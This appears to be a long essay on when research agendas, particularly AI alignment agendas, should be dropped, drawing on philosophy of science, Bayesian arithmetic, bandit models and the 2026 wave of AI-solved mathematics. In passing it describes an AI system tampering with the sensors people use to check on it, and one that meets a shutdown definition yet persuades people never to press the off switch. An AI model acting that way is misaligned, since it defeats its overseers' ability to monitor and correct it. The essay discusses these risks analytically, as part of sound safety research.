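The simple calculation includes a, the value of finding that the claim is true, but leaves out c, the value of finding that it is false. Suppose the team estimates that proving its theory impossible would be worth 20 units, and that it has a 40% chance of doing so within five years if the theory is impossible. That adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 20, or 5.6, to the original 1.5. The total of 7.1 is more than the cost, so the team should carry on, mainly for the chance of proving its theory impossible.

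Peirce recommended testing some hypotheses early because they were improbable, provided that they would be easy to dismiss if false. In such cases, an idea is more worth working on because it is less likely to be true, so pursuing an idea cannot just be a weaker way of accepting it.

Nyrup at first leaves cost out of the model, since it isn't clear that money and knowledge can be measured on one scale. He thinks it may be better to treat the budget as a fixed limit and look for the best set of hypotheses it can fund. He also warns that the mathematics can make rough guesses look precise. Rather than calculate, Duerr and Fischer want scientifically competent people to weigh an idea's likely benefits, such as its power to explain or unify, against the effort it will take, and they accept that such people can reasonably disagree. The effort includes learning skills that nobody in the field yet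 has, which is easier if a neighbouring discipline can teach them.

### Deadlines and unfinished work

A short deadline makes people less likely to finish an agenda, but they may not have to finish it themselves. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that they could hand it to AI systems that do research. People could use even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda to direct those systems, and without it they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thought it reasonable to prioritise work that human effort alone could not make practical for decades.

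Nesov's argument does not require a significant chance that advanced AI is far off. It applies especially to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and change themselves. Interpretability research on language models is more likely to have uses soon, so it depends less on being handed over to AI systems. Nesov's proposal corresponds to the move from the second row of the table to the third, but it also requires people to do enough work beforehand to specify what the AI systems should finish.

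One critic who commented on his post agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but asked how much better. The critic guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and pointed out that it takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems. In the example, a tenfold cut would reduce 18 to 1.8, well below the cost. The critic also suspected that theorists find Nesov's argument attractive because it gives them a reason to continue. That may be true of some, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The objection about other uses of time is stronger, though it counts least against work that can be made usable quickly.

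Commenters also disagreed about who will direct the AI researchers. One expected the leaders of AI companies to do so, in which case an agenda they don't respect would probably go nowhere. On this view, theorists should spend their time winning credibility. Another replied that no company keeps its lead for long, so outsiders will be able to use nearly the best models on their own projects. Others doubted this because the companies might use most of their computing power for their own research, or restrict their best models to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, a model only 90 days behind could be far less capable.

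The mathematical results of 2026 give some support to those doubts. OpenAI solved ten open problems with an internal version of a model it had not yet released. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. Outsiders may get similar abilities some months later, but those months could matter for an agenda with a five-year deadline.

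The critic who guessed at a factor of ten also worried about giving AI systems bad ideas. If today's work on agent foundations is mistaken, handing it to them could entrench the mistake, and it might be safer to give them less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about how to check results. Another commenter thought the AI systems could not be trusted with the job. Both objections concern d in Nyrup's model, the harm of accepting something false. Suppose AI labour brings a 10% chance of convincing the team of its theory when the theory is false, and accepting the false theory would do 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 100, or 7, which cancels the net gain in the third row of the table. Nesov's proposal therefore depends on people being able to check the AI systems' work, as well as on how much work the systems produce.

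### Money and visible results

A long agenda depends on many funding decisions. If it needs ten years, each grant lasts two, and the funder renews with a probability of 80% each time, it has a 41% chance of getting all four renewals. Even a funder that is likely to renew each grant will therefore probably end the agenda early.

Renewals also depend on what a funder can see. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth criticizes his own field and imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He continues, and funders keep paying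 him.

Progress is easy to measure, but the work's effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. Wentworth argues that when this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

This story is fairly convincing because nobody in it has to be foolish or dishonest. Alice's decision is a good example of a practical ending. She learned that she was unlikely to solve the problem, and nothing in the story suggests that it has no solution. Debate is a weaker example of Bob's easy problem. Trials of debate exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and later researchers proved a partial solution, so tangible results led people towards a hard problem.

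Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, another imaginary researcher, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as hoping that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they would find his explanation unfair. It is also hard to test, because he expects anyone who is argued out of one justification to find another.

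Wentworth also takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. A later reviewer of his post replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Wentworth's own model allows for this, since an easy problem can be the better choice if it has a high chance of success and moderate value. Their disagreement is therefore about the value of the easier work, and neither a grant renewal nor a refusal can settle that.

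### Who can do the work

Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. In his account, the field has recruited mainly from university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He thinks typical science and engineering students from these clubs lack the technical knowledge to see how to start on the hardest problems, which he believes takes roughly the knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the present field.

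The reviewer who defended prioritising by tractability said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The same reviewer said that the field was growing every year, including in agent foundations. Another reviewer found the points about recruitment and flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought that people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. These reviews weaken Wentworth's description of the whole field more than his claim that a few agendas need rare skills.

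A shortage of people can hold back a theory whose merits are not in doubt. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. After a productive first decade, it stagnated outside the mainstream of physics from about 1925 to 1955, then revived as more people worked on it. A funder in 1940 who judged the theory by its recent progress would have seen little reason to support it.

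Physicists may also find hard problems approachable because they can check their answers by running an experiment or looking at astronomical data. Someone with an elegant theory of idealised agents may have no way to find out whether it will apply to the AI systems that people actually build. When physicists lack such checks, as with string theory, they too argue about whether the work deserves more money. The lack of checks is a serious objection to Wentworth's remedy, since more talented theorists would still need some way to discover their mistakes. It is also a respectable reason for a student or funder to prefer other work, but like the other reasons, it leaves open whether the theory is true.

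Potential recruits also notice who has left. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that many people concluded any approach like agent foundations was doomed after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered it, essentially declared defeat. If so, they treated the institute's decision about what to pursue as a judgment on the ideas, and an agenda that already had few researchers became harder to staff.

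### How far the cost of mathematics has fallen

Open mathematical problems are being resolved much faster than when Wentworth and Nesov wrote, which changes the calculation for mathematical agendas. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general theorems, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

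The costs are also small. In August 2026, OpenAI said the computation needed to find its ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computation.

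OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times as much, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That is still very little for an open research problem. A theoretical team that stopped in 2024 because its proofs would take ten people ten years should not assume the proofs would take that long now.

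One of the October results was a proof that the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2, followed about six weeks later. Estimates of which problems are out of reach can therefore become outdated within months.

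The October results also included some evidence for Nesov's view that AI systems can take up human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He and Sabine Braun had used it in one paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. The technique and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered very far apart. But these were finished papers with proved results, and an AI system has much less to work with when a theory is half-built and its definitions are uncertain.

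### Proving theorems and finding definitions

Each problem on djbinder's list had been stated before an AI system solved it, and stating a problem well can be a large part of the work. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many problems, some of them unclear, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Bloom at least knew what sort of mathematics Erdős had in mind. Researchers in agent foundations, which a group called Resolution has since restarted, often have to decide what the question is.

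Automatic checking helps much less with that task. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its authors intended. This was hardly a problem for the October theorem about the zeta function. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library. But no library contains an agreed definition of an AI system that lets people switch it off.

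Suppose the team in the example defines such a system as one that never resists once someone presses the off switch. An AI system might quickly prove that a certain kind of training always produces systems that meet this definition. But a system could meet it and still persuade people never to press the switch. The proof would be correct, but the team would have learned little about the danger it had in mind. No proof checker would detect the mistake, because the mistake is in the definition.

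The work on debate had the same two parts. Once researchers had defined a stable argument, they could state a theorem about when an honest debater wins. A good theorem-proving system might now find the proof much faster than they did. But somebody still had to think of a definition that made the theorem possible and covered enough real arguments to be useful, and whether it covers enough is not a mathematical question.

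Suppose the original 5% chance of finishing in five years combines a 10% chance of finding the right definitions with a 50% chance of then proving what the team needs. If AI systems make the proofs certain but don't help with the definitions, the chance of finishing rises only to 10%. The expected value is then 3, still below the cost of 5, so the agenda stays closed. To reach the 40% in the table, the team's chance of finding the right definitions must also rise from 10% to 40%.

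AI systems may turn out to be good at that too. Their proofs already contain new ideas. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, but they were stuck because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable kind of formula. OpenAI's model proved, without using such a definition, that no such algorithm exists. However, the model had a fixed question and could check whether it had answered it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them, and notes that people could also leave that task to AI. The old cost estimates are probably far too high for an agenda whose conjectures are already written down, but cheaper proofs are weaker evidence that an agenda that still lacks its definitions has become affordable.

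## What a lack of progress does and does not show

An agenda that runs out of time or money may still have had a true core claim. A critic could reply that true ideas usually lead to results, and results attract grants and recruits. If a team has little to show after years of work, perhaps its ideas are wrong, and that is why it lacks money and staff.

### Degenerating programmes

Lakatos developed a careful version of this complaint in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971). He counts a research programme as progressing while its members keep predicting new facts with some success, and as degenerating when they can only explain facts already discovered by chance or by members of a rival programme. For instance, followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, whereas followers of Tycho Brahe, who held that the Sun circled the Earth, only fitted the phases into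 their system later.

This test does not depend on funding, because a degenerating programme can have a large staff and publish constantly. If the three deception researchers had spent five well-funded years redescribing other people's findings in terms of their trace, without predicting anything themselves, it would be hard to believe that they only needed more time.

Lakatos did not demand progress at every step, and he thought that a programme lagging far behind its rival could still recover. One of his examples is Prout's 1815 idea about atomic weights. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that it had no foundation. According to Lakatos, Stas had grown tired of a programme whose successes were never decisive. Physicists rescued the idea only after 1910, so any deadline shorter than about 95 years would have ended the programme too soon.

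Paul Feyerabend thought this leniency deprived Lakatos's standard of practical force. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argued that the standard needs a time limit, since an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. But if scientists may wait at all, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" He called a standard with no limit a "verbal ornament" because it forbids nothing.

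Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. He thought scientists could rationally stay with a losing programme as long as they didn't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk.

Feyerabend was right that this rule doesn't stop anyone from continuing to pursue an agenda. It still has some value because it requires them to be honest about the agenda's record. However, Lakatos conceded that a further principle is needed to connect his appraisals of agendas with truth. Without one, a critic can show that an agenda is degenerating, but not that it is false, or even how much its poor record raises the probability that it is false.

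### What five silent years are worth

We can work this out with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far to change a belief after seeing new evidence. It uses priors, which are the probabilities of each possibility before seeing the evidence, and likelihoods, which are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if each possibility were true.

Suppose 100 agendas look equally promising at the start. The core claim is false in 40 of them, another 40 are sound but slow, and 20 are sound and fast. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) After five years, none of the 40 false agendas has produced a real result. A slow agenda has a 90% chance of still having no result, so 36 of the 40 slow ones have none either, and neither do 4 of the 20 fast ones. Of the 80 agendas without a result, 40 are false, so the chance that any one of them has a false core claim has risen from 0.4 to 0.5.

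Written as a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the same calculation is

P(false | no result) = P(false) × P(no result | false) ÷ P(no result)

= 0.4 × 1 ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.5

Suppose instead that all 100 teams run a decisive test in their first year. Of the 40 false agendas, 36 fail the test and 4 pass by luck. Six of the 60 sound agendas also fail, because of bad labels or a faulty detector, which is the possibility that Duhem raised. So 36 of the 42 agendas that fail are false, or about 86%.

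Finally, suppose that new forecasts of AI progress shorten everyone's deadline and all 100 teams stop at once. Forty of the agendas are still false. The teams would have stopped whether their claims were true or not, so an onlooker learns nothing about the claims from their stopping.

| What happened | Likelihood if false | If sound but slow | If sound and fast | Chance the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
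| Five years without a result | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A failed test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| A stop caused only by a new deadline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

The critic is therefore partly right, because five years without reported progress do count against the core claim. But they are much weaker evidence than a failed test, and a good deal weaker than most people would probably guess.

A lack of progress is far better evidence about an agenda's speed than about its truth. Of the 80 agendas still without a result, 76 are either false or slow, so the chance that such an agenda will deliver nothing soon has risen from 80% to 95%. A funder who needs results within a few years now has an excellent reason to leave. But an onlooker who hears that the funder left should put the odds that the idea was true at fifty-fifty.

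The bottom row of the table holds only if the deadline was the only reason the team stopped. A team with private doubts may welcome a new forecast as a respectable reason to quit. If 90% of teams with false claims would stop after such a forecast, but only 60% of teams with sound claims would, then stopping raises the probability that the claim is false to 0.5, the same level as after the five years of silence.

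### Waiting longer

In the example, silence takes a very long time to become strong evidence that an agenda is false. If the agendas keep producing results at the same rates, the chance that a silent one is false is 0.55 after ten years and 0.60 after twenty. It takes about 85 years to reach 0.86, the figure for a single failed test. The chance rises fastest in the early years, when the fast agendas produce results and are ruled out. The agendas still silent after that are a mixture of slow and false ones, which look almost the same from outside.

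Economists study this kind of waiting with a model in which someone chooses between a safe option and a risky one. In Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, the risky option may pay off after a random wait. Horner and Skrzypacz, in a survey of such models, explain that breakthroughs come if and only if the option is good. The chance of having seen nothing after t years of work on a good option is

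P(no result | sound) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which breakthroughs arrive. The slow agendas in the example have an average wait of about 47 years and the fast ones about three.

The t in this formula measures time spent working, which can differ a lot from calendar time. If the researchers spent only half their time on the agenda, five calendar years would amount to two and a half years of work, and the chance that the agenda is false would rise only to 0.46. Keller and colleagues also found that when several players face the same risky option, each is tempted to let the others experiment, so together they experiment too little. Ten research groups may therefore be interested in an agenda for five years and do very little work on it between them.

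Some kinds of research are slow even when they go well. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest model they could not reject gives each open conjecture about a 1% chance of being settled per year, or an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, a conjecture has a 95% chance of still being open after five years.

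Hisano and Sornette warn that their data are limited. Conjectures that stay unsolved for a long time become famous and get listed, while those solved within a few years often don't, so the true average time to a solution is probably shorter. The rate is also out of date for problems that AI systems can attempt, as the wave of proofs in 2026 showed. If AI systems have worked hard on a precisely stated conjecture without finding a proof, that failure is now more informative than five years of human failure used to be.

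A lack of progress may still be weak evidence about whether the conjecture is true, because the same systems can look for a disproof. If an agenda has neither succeeded nor been refuted, that mainly shows that the question is hard. In the earlier example of 100 agendas, if researchers had a 30% chance of refuting each false one within five years, 28 of the 40 false agendas would still be open, alongside the 40 sound ones. The chance that an open agenda is false would then be 0.41, almost the same as at the start.

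### When silence is strong evidence

How much a lack of progress shows depends on how likely a sound agenda was to have produced something by now. The figures below use the same 40% prior and again assume that a false agenda never produces a real result.

| Chance that a sound agenda would still have no result | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
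| 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 |

The original example corresponds to 0.67, the average over the slow and fast agendas. In the bottom row, nine out of ten sound agendas would have had a result by now. Having none is therefore as damaging as a failed test, because the agenda's supporters had good reason to expect a result.

Physicists have faced this problem with supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner. Many of them hoped the Large Hadron Collider would find these partners, but it has found none. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, calculated how imaginary physicists with different starting attitudes should react to this result. An optimist's confidence in the kind of supersymmetry that colliders might reveal falls from 82% to 61%, a moderate's from 69% to 54%, and a pessimist's from 22% to 19%.

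These drops are small partly because Dawid and Wells gave half of the theory's prior probability to versions in which the collider would be expected to find nothing. Finding nothing was therefore half as likely if supersymmetry was right as if it was wrong. The mass of the Higgs boson, which fitted supersymmetry well, then reversed part of the drop. Physicists had proposed those versions by 2005, before the collider started, so they were not invented to explain away its results. A critic could more reasonably question whether they deserved as much as half of the prior probability, which is a matter of judgement.

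A more specific version of the theory did much worse. In *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) examined a version that limited how heavy the partners could be. They found that data from the collider and its predecessor cut its odds by a factor of roughly 100, relative to a standard theory plus a simple dark matter particle. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should then have given the constrained one a probability of about 1%. Most of the drop came from searches for the Higgs boson, which left little of the range that the constrained version allowed. The drop therefore reflects more than a failure to find anything, but it shows how much more heavily evidence can count against a theory that makes definite predictions.

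### Stating milestones in advance

After five years without progress, the supporters of an agenda can always say that it was the slow kind all along. In the example, if their idea is sound, they are probably right, because by then a sound agenda is nine times as likely to be slow as fast.

But suppose they had won their first grant by promising a result within three years, and so had treated the agenda as probably fast. With priors of 0.4 for false, 0.1 for sound but slow, and 0.5 for sound and fast, the same lack of progress raises the chance that the agenda is false to 0.68 instead of 0.5. If nobody wrote down the original expectation, supporters can switch between the two sets of priors without anyone noticing, perhaps including themselves. Critics can cheat too, by claiming afterwards that any decent idea would have worked within two years.

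Researchers pursuing an agenda can prevent both by stating their milestones at the start. A useful milestone names a result, the amount of work it should take, and the chances of getting that result if the core claim is true and if the claim is false. The deception team might write that after four person-years its detector should catch 80% of deceptive answers from a family of models it has never seen. It might put the chance of this at 85% if the trace exists and 10% if it doesn't. If the team does the work and misses the milestone, the chance that the claim is false rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 0.07. If the grant ends after one person-year, everyone can see that the team did too little work for the missed milestone to count against the claim.

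A promise to publish five papers would be much less useful. A competent team can usually publish five papers about a false idea, so meeting the target would be almost no evidence about whether the core claim is true.

Milestones can also mislead if people are too sure of them. Grand unified theories treat three of the forces of nature as aspects of one. In the early 1980s, physicists expected to see protons decay if these theories were right. In 1983 an American experiment reported that protons last at least 19 times as long as generally expected, and enthusiasm for the theories waned. According to Dawid and Wells, the physicists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations, and a much longer lifetime was compatible with some of the theories. New measurements revived interest in the early 1990s.

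Physicists had reacted as if their case belonged near the bottom row of the last table, when it belonged somewhere higher up. But they had published the prediction and the reasoning behind it, so later physicists could find out which part was wrong.

Stated milestones also partly answer Feyerabend. No single time limit suits every agenda, but the proponents of each can say what progress they expect and by when. If they miss a milestone, they may still wait a little longer, but they will have fallen short of their own forecast, and a funder can decide whether to continue funding them. Milestones don't help with an ill-posed question, because it has no agreed result to wait for.

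### Whether "exhausted" is a separate verdict

People often say that an agenda has run its course, and they seem to mean neither that it was false nor that the money ran out. Shaw (2021) argues in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit* that Duhem's idea of "good sense" covers this judgement. Since a failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong, Duhem left the decision to give up a theory to scientists' good sense. Recent commentators have mostly taken this as a talent for choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Shaw argues that it is instead the ability to recognise when a theory is no longer fruitful and scientists should stop working on it.

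On this reading, scientists must have pursued the theory far enough to judge where it is heading. They must also broadly agree, and know enough of their subject's history to understand which problems the theory was meant to solve and how scientists have dealt with its past failures.

Shaw's main example is the theory that light consists of particles, which physicists pursued for more than 200 years. From 1801 its defenders found it increasingly hard to explain how beams of light interfere with one another and bend around obstacles. Jean-Baptiste Biot, one of the most forceful of them, eventually gave the theory up. Duhem thought Biot would have lacked good sense if he had held out longer, although he would not have broken any rule of logic.

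Lakatos complained that Duhem had left too much to unspoken common sense, and offered his own tests of progress as a replacement. But he admitted in a footnote that people need common sense to apply those tests too. Shaw mentions harder problems with relying on common sense. Scientists may go on disagreeing indefinitely. They may also drop a theory too early, as the philosopher Hasok Chang has argued chemists did with phlogiston. And physicists later revived part of the particle theory of light, which common sense had supposedly ruled out.

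Shaw says that for Duhem, a settled consensus of this kind amounts to a refutation. That seems too strong. In the case of light, physicists had two reasons to stop. The theory kept failing to explain what they saw, which is evidence that it was false, at least in the form they held. They also had a more promising rival to work on, which is a reason to switch even if the old theory is true. Their verdict that the theory was exhausted combined both reasons, so someone who hears only the verdict can't tell how much each contributed. In the example of the 100 agendas, it would be fair to call an agenda "exhausted" if it had a 95% chance of being false or slow, even though the chance that it is false is only 50%.

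Sometimes a team has money, time and no bad results, but nobody can think of what to try next. This kind of exhaustion looks like a form of intractability in which the scarce resource is ideas. There is a case for treating it as a separate verdict, since more funding would not help and nothing has counted against the core claim. Chemists had reached roughly this point with Prout's programme by the late nineteenth century. No method of purification had solved the problem with chlorine, and the missing idea came from physicists who were working on something else.

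## Why a field stops learning about an agenda it no longer tries

When a team gives up because it has run out of ideas, money or time, others could still find out whether its core claim was true. They usually don't, because the evidence would have to come from work nobody is doing any more. Statisticians and economists study this problem with a model called the two-armed bandit, after an old nickname for slot machines.

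A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes the choice as a trade-off between exploration (trying each machine to find the best one) and exploitation (playing the machine that seems best so far). For researchers, the machines are rival agendas and each play is a project.

Suppose option A is an established method that succeeds on 45% of projects, and everyone knows this. Option B is new. It would succeed on 60% of projects, but the chooser doesn't know that and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, Bayes' rule gives a simple estimate of B's rate after s successes in n trials:

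estimate = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Before any trials, the estimate is 1/2, which is better than 0.45, so the chooser tries B. If the first trial fails, which happens with probability 0.4, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the chooser prefers A. Projects that use A provide no evidence about B, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the chooser never tries B again.

The chooser can still drop B after an early success. One success followed by two failures brings the estimate to 2/5, which is also below 0.45. Counting every run of bad luck that could push the estimate below that threshold, the chooser has about a 61% chance of eventually dropping the better option for good. If the chooser committed in advance to ten trials before judging B, the chance would be 17%, and with fifty trials it would be under 2%.

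The chooser in this example updates correctly after every trial but thinks only about the next project. Someone who looked further ahead would test B for longer, but Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that this does not guarantee finding the better option. He studied a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices and values future profits less than present ones. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, explain that he asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. For a seller with a limited list of prices, the answer is generally no. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experiments. Each trial of a doubtful price gives up some of the profit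 the seller expects from the price that looks best. At some point another trial no longer seems worth the lost profit, and the seller may then settle on the wrong price.

A seller can also stop learning while still making sales. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give a chance of one half. A seller who is two-thirds sure of the second formula, and wants the most expected profit from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Whatever that customer does is equally likely under either formula, so the seller stays two-thirds sure forever and keeps charging 1, although the best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is true and 1.33 if the second is. A research team is in much the same position if it publishes only papers it could have written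 whether or not its core claim was true.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) suggest that organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change because they learn by repeating whatever has worked, not because of their character, as people tend to assume. Denrell and March call the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

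The effect depends on a difference between two kinds of error, which Denrell describes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People who overrate an option try it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it avoid it, so their mistake goes uncorrected. If 100 people separately faced the choice between A and B, about 61 would end up believing that B was worse than A. The other 39 would keep using B and come to estimate its success rate at about 60%. None would go on believing for long that B succeeded 90% of the time.

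This doesn't mean people should raise their estimate of every option they have dropped. If the success rates of new options were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those that failed their first trial would succeed a third of the time on average, as the chooser believes. But about 30% of them would be better than A, and nobody would find out which because nobody would try them again.

Denrell also extends the argument to people who use a disliked option less often but don't drop it. They have fewer chances to correct a low estimate than a high one, so their beliefs still end up biased. A field that keeps one part-time researcher on an unpopular agenda will therefore probably be slow to correct its mistakes about that agenda.

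### When a whole community stops trying

One person's bad luck needn't stop the rest of a community, but people who can see each other's results may all stop for the same reason. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) gives a simple case in which people choose one after another and everyone sees the earlier results. Suppose people expect a reward of 0.6 from the first option and 0.5 from the second, and each option always gives the same reward. The first person picks the first option and gets 0.55. That still beats the 0.5 expected from the second, so everyone else picks the first option too, and nobody learns that the second would have given 0.9.

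*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as very typical in theory, because individuals are reluctant to explore for the sake of others. The mathematical results behind this claim prove that the failures have a positive probability, which may be small, in many kinds of learning problem.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applies the idea to scientists. He imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they know. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they try it. It is better, but both get disappointing results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

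When the four share these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now prefers the new treatment, so they stop trying it. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers. Each began with a random belief about the new treatment, used whichever treatment seemed better, and updated on the results of everyone they were in contact with. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old treatment or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others they saw everyone's.

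The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but took longer. Zollman also tested every possible pattern of contacts among six people and found that groups with fewer links tended to be slower but more reliable. When only one of the six was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody using it a round later. Everyone in the connected group saw unlucky results at once, whereas in a sparse group somebody usually kept collecting data.

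The sparse groups do better because their members disagree for a time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe a second, 2010 version of the model in which Zollman got a similar benefit by giving researchers initial beliefs that were hard to shift. But the disagreement has to end at some point. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different things can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

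Rosenstock and colleagues found that restricting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's rate to 0.51, with ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points. It vanished at 0.525. Larger groups also gained little accuracy from restricted communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

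Sparse communication helps when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference in merit between the options. Many alignment agendas have few researchers and little data, but no one knows whether rival agendas are nearly equal in merit. Even in difficult cases, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies to withholding good data. A field can instead keep some stubborn researchers who go on testing an option that looks worse, or demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory.

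This criticism seems right, and it makes the models a poor argument for secrecy or isolation. It also suggests that large groups with plenty of data seldom drop the better option by bad luck. But Rosenstock and colleagues too find that temporary diversity matters in all the models they discuss. And despite their criticism, once everyone in Zollman's 2007 model has mistakenly settled on the old treatment, no further results can bring them back to the better one.

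### The case of stomach ulcers

Philosophers often illustrate these models with research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. In the nineteenth century some researchers blamed excess acid and others blamed bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. For the next three decades most researchers concentrated on acid. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in Australia identified *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of ulcers.

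Palmer had missed the bacteria because his tissue stain was unsuitable for finding them. A silver stain would have been much better. On the traditional account, which comes mainly from Warren and Marshall, almost everyone believed Palmer and gave up on bacteria. Zollman used this account as an example of a misleading result spreading too widely.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much bacterial research Palmer could have stopped. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed the 162 relevant ones they could obtain. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other causes, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word formed from it. Most researchers seem to have dropped the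 bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything about it.

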